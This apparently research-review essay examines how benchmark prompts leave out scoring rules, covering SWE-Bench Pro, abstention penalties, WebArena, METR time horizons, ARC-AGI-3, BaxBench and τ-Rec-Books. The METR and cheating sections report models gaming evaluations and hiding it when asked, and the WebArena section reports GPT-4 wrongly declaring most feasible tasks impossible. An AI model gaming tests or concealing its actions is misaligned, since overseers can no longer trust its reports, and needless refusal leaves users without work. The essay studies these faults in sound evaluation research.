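| Model | Original SWE-Bench Pro | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 39.6% | 70.2% |

Training raised the larger model's score by 7.7 points on the original benchmark and 21.4 points on the revised one. The original version seems to have hidden much of the improvement, as one would expect if a better model writes more working code for unfair tests to reject. But the comparison combines the effects of all the revisions. Liu and colleagues had also rewritten some of their training issues to state what the tests required, which may have better prepared the trained models for the revised version's detailed prompts.

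There is also some doubt about what changed between the two versions. Dan and colleagues write that they left every reference solution as it was and never edited a test to agree with a prompt. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared 71 tasks across the two versions. Only the prompt text changed in 37, but 28 had different tests, and three had a different reference solution. In those three, all from one project, the old reference solution fails the new tests. Some of the 28 may have only had irrelevant tests removed, but the rewritten solutions contradict Dan and colleagues' account. Anyone using the two versions to measure the effect of a repaired prompt should first check that the task's tests are the same in both.

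### How common the problem is elsewhere

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) looked for unstated names and file paths in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents complete a series of dependent changes to a project. Ding wrote a program that traces every name, path and piece of fixed text a test depends on, whereas Aggarwal and Hu had language models rate the tests. On material held out for checking the program, 89.2% of the problems it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real problems.

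Of 98 milestones, 25 had a test that relied on a name or path an agent could neither read in the specification nor infer. The affected parts of the projects failed in 80.6% of published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem, though the gap might partly reflect a difference in difficulty. In a more direct experiment, removing a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the tests for that part from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. As in the pylint task, the tests then could not check anything else.

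The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the names used in the original software. Removing these tests hardly changed the overall ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone, but it shifted their scores on individual projects.

Ding also examined four other benchmarks and found that the rate depended on how their builders had written the tasks. A third or more of the tasks had the problem when the specifications were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to suit the tests. OpenAI's results for two benchmarks that people had screened were less encouraging. The results may differ partly because the audits counted different things. A search for missing names and paths would not catch a case like the SymPy task, where the tests covered two issues the agent never saw.

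## Unstated rules about guessing, giving up and permitted methods

A prompt can describe the required output completely and still leave out how different outcomes are scored. A model that is unsure of an answer needs to be told whether a wrong answer scores lower than a blank. An agent stuck on a task needs to be told whether it can earn credit by reporting that the task is impossible, and whether a shortcut would count if it found one.

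### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If a model's answer has probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when c − t(1 − c)/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > t(1 − c), which simplifies to c > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence c exceeds the threshold t.

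At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions. Its expected score is 60 points under plain accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. If it answers every question under the penalty, it would on average gain 60 points from right answers and lose 120 from the 40 wrong ones. Its total would be −60, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank.

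Most models are more confident in some answers than others. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and 60% confident in the other 50.

| What the model does | Expected score, plain accuracy | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Answers only the 50 it is surer of | 45 | 30 |
| Answers none | 0 | 0 |

A model scores best by answering every question if only accuracy counts, but by skipping questions it is likely to get wrong if wrong answers lose enough points. If the model isn't told which rule applies, it can't choose the right strategy, so its score depends partly on whether it learned in training to guess or abstain.

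*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold, t, and the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Some human exams, including India's JEE, already tell candidates the penalty. For plain accuracy, where t is 0, the paper suggests telling the model to make its best guess even if it is unsure.

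Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave at most partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They argue that stating the threshold matters more than its exact value. If the prompt states it, one model can be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, the model has no indication of whether caution or guessing will score better, and only a model that is always right can be the best under every rule.

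### Models that were told the rule

In several experiments, stating the rule changed models' behaviour much less than maximising the expected score would require. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed abstention, asked for the highest expected score and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than about 99% confident. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their rate of wrong answers hardly changed.

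*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar result on three question sets of varying difficulty. Models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties made abstaining often the best policy.

In other experiments, models responded more to the threshold, but not by the right amount. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised their scoring rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the revised rule gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold is the same, since answering earns c on average and abstaining earns t. Four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all of them scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

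A model can also abstain too much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used questions with four options, and Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of them when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should almost never have abstained.

Moon's own experiment separates two things a prompt might omit: the value of abstaining and the fact that the model may abstain. He gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. Some prompts stated a threshold in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Others also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

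| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention by 71 points. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make a model more cautious, had almost no effect on abstention when the prompt included the line and slightly reduced it when the prompt did not. The models had mostly reacted to the offer of a particular reply, although comparing only the two prompts at t = 0.75 might suggest that they had understood the scoring rule.

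The line both names that reply and restricts the format. Either could be responsible, but the naming probably matters more. At the same threshold, a request for brevity lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold raised it to 55%.

These results complicate a claim in *Honesty over Accuracy* that prompt format isn't the main reason models fail to abstain. Format had a very large effect on how often the smaller models in Moon's study abstained, but it didn't make them follow the threshold. The two studies agree on that last point.

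Moon tested whether the models had any idea which answers were right by moving the decision whether to answer outside the model. He asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using answers he had already marked, and kept only the answers whose probability exceeded t. This filter kept 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models themselves answered between 7% and 9% of the time at every threshold.

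At t = 0.5, the filter outscored the models' own decisions for all 12 versions, so the models had useful information about their answers that they weren't using. At the higher thresholds, the filter's advantage was small or uncertain. It had also learned from graded answers to the same questions, and when Moon trained it on one question set and used it on another, it sometimes did worse than the "I abstain" line.

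In another test, Moon's prompt also stated how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, then asked the model whether to give it or abstain. The model should give an answer with an 80% chance of being right if the threshold is 50%, and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but the threshold still barely affected its decisions about its own answers.

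Stating the penalty makes the scoring fair, but it doesn't make models good at acting on it. A benchmark can legitimately test whether a model follows a stated penalty. This requires running the same questions at several thresholds rather than measuring a single abstention rate, because a model that follows the rule should abstain more as the threshold rises.

The scorer also needs a definition of abstention, and the prompt should state it. When Moon's prompts gave only the threshold, the grading model often counted vague replies as abstentions even though their first sentence didn't decline to answer. Nearly every abstention in three of the four model families was a reply like this. A simpler scorer that looked for a declared refusal would have counted these replies as attempts and found almost no abstentions in those families.

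Training may help, though it can teach something narrower than the rule. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds was more consistent, but the added sentence had the same effect on it.

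*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims the first successful training of a single model to follow different stated targets. The target is accuracy on the questions the model answers, which is not quite the same as the threshold derived above. In the 100-question example, answering everything meets a 75% target but earns 0 points under the penalty, while answering only the half the model is surer of earns 30. A model told to "be at least 75% accurate" has therefore not been told to skip each question it is less than 75% sure of, as "answer only when you are more than 75% sure" would require.

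### When the right answer is to give up

Some benchmarks include tasks that nobody can complete, to test whether an agent will say so. *WebArena* (2023), an early test of agents that use websites, has 812 tasks on copies of shopping, discussion and software sites. One task is to find a shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site. To pass, the agent must report that the task can't be done.

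The standard prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The researchers also ran two models without this hint.

| Model and prompt | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the hint | 8.63% | 77.78% | 11.70% |
| GPT-4, without it | 13.02% | 44.44% | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5, with the hint | 6.44% | 58.33% | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5, without it | 6.06% | 8.33% | 6.16% |

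The hint made GPT-4 much better at recognising impossible tasks but worse at feasible ones, 54.9% of which it wrongly declared impossible. The percentages fit 36 impossible tasks and 776 feasible ones, so with the hint GPT-4 correctly identified about 12 more impossible tasks but completed about 34 fewer feasible ones. GPT-3.5 identified about 18 more impossible tasks and completed no fewer feasible ones. As a result, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 3 points overall with the hint, compared with 8 without it.

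The hint's effect on the overall score also depends on the share of impossible tasks. The hint raised GPT-4's success on impossible tasks by 33 points and lowered its success on feasible ones by 4.4. If about 12% of the tasks had been impossible instead of 4%, the two effects would have cancelled out. With a larger share, the hint would have raised the overall score.

The agent faced much the same choice as a model deciding whether to guess. Reporting that a task is impossible earns a point only if it is, and carrying on earns a point only if the agent finishes. To maximise its score, an agent should give up when the task is more likely to be impossible than the agent is to finish it. The hint included permission to give up but not the low share of impossible tasks, which makes giving up without clear evidence unlikely to earn a point.

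These are old models with low scores, and current agents may react differently, but the hint is still hard to judge. A careful assistant would report a missing phone number without being told to, so the requirement is arguably implied, and GPT-4 met it on 16 of the 36 tasks without the hint. A benchmark can reasonably leave an agent to find out that a task is impossible, just as some benchmarks leave it to work out the goal. But the scorer should then accept any clear statement that the task can't be done, since the agent can't know that a particular phrase is required.

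More recent work suggests that inviting models to abstain makes them leave more answerable questions unanswered. All of the questions in Moon's experiment were answerable, yet the "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt gave no threshold. Moon cites two other studies from 2026 with similar results. In one, an instruction to say "I don't know" sharply reduced the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered. In the other, adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention.

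*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions from which the correct option has been removed. The prompt offers 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. The study compares several prompts that invite the model to abstain. One tells the model only to maximise its expected score and never mentions that every option may be wrong.

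Suppose three options remain and the model can't rule any of them out. If it assumes that one must be right, each has a one-in-three chance, so guessing raises its expected score at the two smaller penalties and leaves it unchanged at the largest. The model would be applying the scoring rule correctly and still lose points, because it wasn't told that every option might be wrong. That excuse is weaker on an easy question, since a model asked for 2 + 2 and offered 3, 5 and 6 can work out that no option is right. Results on questions with no right option are therefore easier to interpret when the researcher also knows whether the model can answer the original version.

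A benchmark should therefore report scores on feasible and impossible tasks separately. An evaluation with only impossible tasks would reward an agent that always gave up. Anthropic gives similar advice about agents that can search the web. Testing only whether an agent searches when it should will encourage it to search for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers also include questions that need no search.

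### Stopping at the stated target

An agent also has to decide when its work is good enough. In the METR tasks mentioned earlier, the instructions told agents to reach a target score, but the scorer required them to exceed it. With a target of 90%, for example, an agent that stopped at exactly 90% would fail.

The prompt instructed the model to "reach" the target, but the scorer accepted only results that exceeded it. The prompt therefore contained a wrong rule, like the Open Library prompt that called for one space when the test expected two. The mismatch affects only results that exactly equal the target, so it matters most when scores move in whole steps or an agent adjusts its work until it meets the number. Anthropic says that METR found several such tasks but doesn't give a figure for how much they affected any model's result. Changing "reach" to "exceed" in the prompt or having the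 scorer accept a tie would fix the mismatch.

Such a fault could also affect the benchmark's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people generally receive the same instructions as the agents, and that METR bases these estimates on people's successful attempts. If a person stopped at the stated target, METR might have counted the attempt as a failure and left it out of the estimate.

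### Three results from the same runs

When a task is very hard or impossible, an agent may find a way to pass without doing the work. According to a 2025 analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure how often agents cheated. Some leading models did so in most cases. How a scorer treats these passes can affect a model's score more than anything about the model itself.

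METR's benchmark estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how METR treated the runs in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
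| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Its tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave an especially wide interval because it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

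An invented example shows why none of the three treatments measures the model's ability correctly. Suppose a model could do 50 of 100 tasks by permitted methods. It takes a shortcut on 20 tasks, only five of which it could have done by permitted methods. It uses permitted methods on the other 80 and succeeds on 45.

| Treatment of the 20 shortcuts | Score |
|---|---|
| Failures | 45% |
| Discarded | 56% |
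| Successes | 65% |

The true figure is 50%. Counting the shortcuts as failures makes the score too low because the model could have done five of those tasks without a shortcut. Discarding them makes the score too high because the remaining tasks are easier for this model. If it had taken shortcuts mostly on tasks it could do, discarding them would have made the score too low.

METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, but its post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't quote the task instructions, so readers can't check what they said about permitted methods. METR defines cheating for the benchmark as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. That definition covers both written prohibitions and expectations that may never have appeared in the prompt, and the post doesn't separate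 the runs that broke one from the runs that broke the other.

METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can influence how often models cheat, but it reports no experiment on this. Running a model on the same tasks with and without a statement of which methods are allowed would show how much of the cheating rate depends on the missing statement. It would also supply honest attempts at some of the tasks for which METR now has no usable data.

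METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

### Shouldn't a model know not to cheat?

A model that extracts a hidden answer to pass a test has done something wrong, and few people would excuse it just because the prompt didn't mention hidden answers. Conduct can be wrong without breaking a written rule, as when a job applicant copies from the examiner's notes.

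METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable tendencies, based on what it and OpenAI had observed. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on a set of cybersecurity challenges cheated, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute counted actions outside the scope of the task as cheating, as well as those the rules expressly forbade. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Hiding an action is bad conduct even if the rule against it was unclear.

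Counting a shortcut as a failure may be a fair response to the model's conduct, but it doesn't establish that the model was unable to do the task. Similarly, marathon organisers can disqualify a runner who finishes by bicycle, whether or not the rules mention bicycles, but neither the disqualification nor the finishing time shows how fast the person can run. To measure capability, the evaluator has to decide which methods count, tell the model and observe it using them.

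NIST argues that a solution the evaluator didn't intend makes a measurement less valid, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This is right about the measurement, since a pass obtained through a loophole doesn't show the skill the task was built to test. But a model can infer the evaluator's intention only from the specification, and some methods are much less clearly forbidden than reading hidden answers.

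A prompt may not say what a model can use web search for. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. Evaluators plainly don't want models to look up an answer key, but they probably accept looking up a software manual. A published account of how someone solved a similar problem could be either acceptable or not. When agents have a search tool but no instructions about it, a cautious one may avoid legitimate help while another uses everything it can find.

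An unintended method may even be the better one. Anthropic describes a task in which its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to book a flight under an airline's policy. The model found a loophole in the policy and failed the evaluation as written. Anthropic considered the model's solution better for the customer, though the airline might disagree. If the task was meant to test finding the best result within the policy's wording, the model should have passed, but if it was meant to test respecting the policy's purpose, the prompt should have included that requirement.

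Unstated limits also make comparisons between models unfair. Of two equally able models, the one that respects an unwritten limit will score lower if the scorer doesn't notice the other's shortcuts. If the scorer does notice them and counts them as failures, the order may reverse. Some models will still break the rules when the permitted methods are stated, but the evaluator can then treat the violation as a finding about the model's conduct and keep it separate from the capability score.

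## When the model is meant to work out the rule

Some benchmarks leave rules out of the prompt on purpose because they test, in part, whether the model can work out what the user wants. This is fair only if the model had some way of finding the rule.

### Why leave anything out

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a small program that saves versions of the files in a folder and restores them later. The request doesn't say that the program must never overwrite files outside that folder. Most developers would prevent this anyway, since it could destroy someone's work. A hidden test for it would enforce a rule that isn't in the prompt. But if the benchmark's author adds the rule to the prompt, the test no longer shows whether the agent would have thought of the danger. After a few more additions, the prompt becomes a checklist that few users would write, and the agent only has to follow it.

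Real requests give much less detail than benchmark prompts. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and found that 88% of the real requests contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. People looking for a film also leave out details at first. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) examined 11,348 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The people seeking a film volunteered only 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin. They gave another 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion.

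A benchmark with full specifications may therefore overstate how well a model does in practice. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks as short, casual requests without changing the underlying task or reference solution. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The loss averaged about 9 points on bug fixes and 4 on feature requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, though the models ranked near it had such similar scores that the change could be due to chance.

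An earlier paper, *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), also rewrote formal issues in the style of real users, but according to Kim and colleagues, it changed several properties of each issue at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones affected the score. Kim and colleagues varied the properties separately. A statement of the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and an explanation of why the user wanted a feature raised success on feature requests by up to 7. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects, so the loss comes mostly from missing content.

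The 6.4 points probably overstate the difference a user would notice. Shortening a prompt makes it more realistic, but it can also create new prompt omissions, because the tests still come from the original fix and may check details that the short request no longer mentions. Someone who wrote "this crashes on empty input" might accept a repair that fails those tests. A real user can also reply when the result is wrong, whereas the agent in this experiment got a single message.

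### Why the score may not generalise

The main argument against treating such a score as a measure of general skill is that models fill some gaps far better than others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models guessed about 41% of unstated requirements, but they did much better on format than on requirements that applied only in particular circumstances. A benchmark tests only the gaps its author chose, and a different selection could produce a very different score.

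A failure also has several possible causes. The agent in the file-versioning example may not know how to keep its writes inside the folder. It may know how but not think of it, or it may think of it and decide that the user wants a program that can write anywhere. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Nor does it distinguish an agent that works out an unstated rule from one that meets it from memory or by luck.

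Leaving a rule out can still be fair if the model has a reasonable way to find it. At least one of these should hold:

- **Discovery:** the agent can find the rule by exploring the task's environment.
- **Convention:** the rule follows from something a competent practitioner would know.
- **Asking:** someone will tell the agent the rule if it asks.

When Tian and colleagues withheld the document containing their private costing rules, the rules met none of these conditions. Their experiment needed rules that the model couldn't obtain, but a benchmark of costing ability should include the rules in the prompt.

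### Discovery in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The published system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game starts with an easy level, where the player can learn the basics by trying things.

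To check that people could find the rules, the foundation paid members of the public to play without task-specific instructions. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. When a game fell short, its developer could study video replays to see where players got stuck. The foundation also ran programs that chose actions at random. It set a limit of one random win per 10,000 tries at a level, but allowed lucky wins on the opening level.

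Both checks are necessary. The sorting task from the first section had two unstated two-way choices, so random choices would produce the required list a quarter of the time. The task would often pass the human check, since two or three out of ten people would succeed on average even if they all guessed. The random check would show that success needs no knowledge of the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, people finish games that random play almost never finishes, so the games must contain enough information to work out the rules.

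The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. That lower standard is enough for judging fairness, because two people finding a rule independently shows that it can be worked out.

The human results also set the scale for scoring. If a baseline player finished a level in h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for that level is

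(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is the median player when everyone who finished the level is ranked by number of actions, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

The published prompt doesn't mention that the number of actions affects the score, and an agent can't discover the scoring formula by playing, so one that cautiously tries every key loses points without knowing it. The benchmark's other omissions are fair, but this one is an ordinary prompt omission. The comparison with people is still reasonably even because their bonus depended on solving games, although some restarted levels to finish them in fewer moves. An instruction to use as few actions as possible would state the scoring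 rule without revealing anything about the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

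| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

At medium effort, the choice of harness changes the score by almost 60 points. Astra can evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, so it probably loses many of its points with the Standard harness by losing track of what it had already learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the same argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. OpenAI was defending its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra fit OpenAI's explanation.

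A harness can also supply some of the insight that the benchmark is meant to test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that handcrafted strategies don't transfer to unfamiliar games, and it excludes such harnesses from its official leaderboard.

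Even a near-perfect score has limited meaning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the open-ended real world. A lawyer drafting a contract can't safely discover a client's wishes by trial and error, the way a player can press a key to see what it does.

### Convention in BaxBench

Secure programming is a better test of professional convention. The plain prompt in *BAXBENCH* asks for a web application without mentioning security, but the scoring includes attacks on the finished program. One task is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the answer. The easiest way to build it is to run the text as code, which would let a stranger run harmful commands on the server. A competent web developer should see that danger without a reminder.

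There is good evidence that these are recognised conventions. The attacks cover 13 kinds of weakness. Nine of them appear in the 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, a US research organisation, and ten fall within the top web security risks listed by OWASP, which publishes security guidance. It is reasonable to expect practitioners to know the weaknesses on such lists.

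BaxBench leaves only the security requirements out of its prompts. It specifies the web addresses that the tests will call and the data they expect, because no convention would let a developer guess these. It writes these specifications in OpenAPI, a standard notation for describing web services. In a separate experiment, three models wrote working programs more often with OpenAPI than with a plain-text version of the specification, by 5.8 to 9.6 points.

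The original experiments compared a prompt that didn't mention security with two that did. A general reminder to follow security best practices considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models tested (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1) but made no significant difference to the other models. Naming the specific weaknesses gave every model its highest rate of programs that were both working and secure, but generally reduced the number of working programs. Claude Opus 4.5's results, given earlier, show the same trade-off between security and working code.

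The score without a reminder measures how often a model writes secure programs unprompted. The score with the weaknesses named is closer to a measure of what the model can do. The researchers call naming the weaknesses unrealistic, because a developer can rarely list them all in advance. For a few applications, including a message board, reminders turned mostly insecure results into almost entirely secure ones. A low score on those tasks without a reminder therefore reflects inattention to security more than a lack of skill.

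The evidence that developers follow these rules by convention is still weaker than the evidence that people can discover the rules in ARC-AGI-3. Experts refined the attacks using programs written by both people and models, but the main experiments compare only models, so they don't show how often a working developer would pass with the plain prompt. If most developers failed too, the score might still be a useful measure of safety, but it would be odd to say that every competent person follows the rules.

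Conventions also tend to settle the general aim but leave the details open. A developer should know to reject weak passwords, but might reasonably set the minimum length at eight characters or twelve. If a test requires a specific minimum, the prompt needs to state it.

### Asking in τ-Rec-Books

An agent may still be able to ask for a rule that is neither in the environment nor a matter of convention. τ-Rec-Books tests this with agents that recommend books from a catalogue of 20,000. Each request comes in three versions with the same requirements and the same acceptable answers. In the first, a simulated user volunteers every requirement at the start. In the second, the user states one requirement and gives the others only when the agent asks about them. In the third, the user withholds at least one requirement even when asked, so the agent has to infer it by proposing books and seeing whether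 the user accepts them.

The table covers requests that at least one book in the catalogue satisfies. The individual results for the four agents are from tests where they used a search tool with filters for fields such as genre and language. The average also includes their results with keyword search.

| Agent | All requirements volunteered | Most given only on request | Some never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
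| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 94.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 41.9% | 15.6% |
| Average, both search tools | 97.5% | 75.6% | 28.3% |

The fall from 97.5% to 75.6% measures elicitation, the skill of getting people to say what they need. The books and requirements are the same in both cases, and the agents nearly always find a suitable book when they know what the user wants. When an agent drew out every available requirement, it succeeded 98% of the time. Otherwise it succeeded 52% of the time, and some of those successes were luck, because popular books often happened to meet requirements the agent hadn't asked about.

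GPT-6.1 Sol did worst because it often didn't ask. In 40% to 49% of its conversations, depending on the search tool, it obtained none of the requirements the user was willing to give. One question naming all the fields would have been enough to get them all.

Leaving these requirements out is fair, since the system prompt tells agents to talk with the user to understand their preferences, and the user answers relevant questions. But the original score describes what GPT-6.1 Sol does by default and doesn't show that it is bad at asking. When Narasimhan and Narasimhan added a sentence warning that the user might have unstated requirements and telling the agent to ask about them first, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rose by 59 points and every agent reached at least 93.1%. A company that puts such a sentence in its own system prompt would get very different behaviour from the same model.

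When the user refuses to state a requirement, the agent has to work it out. Narasimhan and Narasimhan wrote two simple programs to check whether this was possible. One used only the information in the agents' prompt and kept proposing popular books until the user accepted one. It solved 84 of the 135 tasks that had an answer. The other also used the facts that a refusal to answer meant a hidden requirement and that a rejected book failed at least one requirement. It systematically ruled out possibilities and solved 129.

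The agents' original prompt did not include those two facts. In a follow-up on a smaller set of tasks, Narasimhan and Narasimhan first told the agents to ask questions and to propose a book before recommending it. Explaining what refusals and rejections meant then raised success by a further 22.5 points on average, to between 70.8% and 82.5%. An ordinary prompt omission therefore caused some of the failures behind the 28.3%. Even with the explanation, the agents trailed the second program, so a weakness in searching remained.

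All of this depends on a simulated user that Narasimhan and Narasimhan have not yet validated against people. A real customer would probably explain why they disliked a suggestion, which would make the hardest version easier.

### A manager who answers questions

Software benchmarks could let agents ask questions in much the same way. One proposal gives the agent a short request, like one a developer might receive at work, and has a second model act as its manager. The manager has a longer list of requirements. It answers if the agent asks about something on the list, and otherwise gives no further information. The scorer can then fairly enforce every requirement on the list.

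In the sorting task, for example, the agent could ask which order the user wants and how to handle equal amounts. If it submitted a list without asking, the failure would show something about the agent. Narasimhan and Narasimhan mention a similar benchmark, Ambig-SWE, which gives coding agents a full version of an issue, an incomplete one, and an incomplete one with the option of asking questions.

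The manager has to reveal the right amount of information. If one broad request such as "tell me all the requirements" produces the whole list, the benchmark tests whether an agent asks but hardly tests how well it asks. The scorer could give more credit to agents that need fewer questions, but that requires a rule for counting compound questions. For example, "Which field, which direction, and what about ties?" could count as one question or three.

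If the manager says too little, the model will again be scored on rules it was never told. In some of the τ-Rec-Books experiments, language models played the user, with the same facts and disclosure rules as the rule-based version. They gave the agent every available requirement in only about half of the conversations where the rule-based user would have answered if asked, compared with 84.7% for the rule-based user. DeepSeek's success fell by 10.2 points with one of these language-model users and 7.4 with the other. Some of that loss may come from the user's answers rather than the agent's questions. A benchmark with a manager should therefore keep the conversations, so that an auditor can check whether the agent asked about a missing rule and received an answer.

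A benchmark may also reward agents for asking too much. Few people want to be asked how to order two equal records if they don't care about the result. The manager's list should include only requirements that would matter to the person making the request. If nobody would mind either order, the scorer should accept both.

### What the score claims to measure

The hidden test in the file-versioning example is a fault if the benchmark is presented as a measure of how well agents implement a written specification. In that case, the prompt should include the rule against overwriting outside files. The test is appropriate if the benchmark is presented as a measure of whether agents write software that is safe to use without detailed supervision, and stating the rule would then defeat the test's purpose.

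Changing what a benchmark claims to measure doesn't justify every omission. An agent working on the pylint task could not find the name `get_annotation` in the project, infer it from convention or ask anyone for it, so the test is defensible only as a measure of whether the model remembered the original fix.

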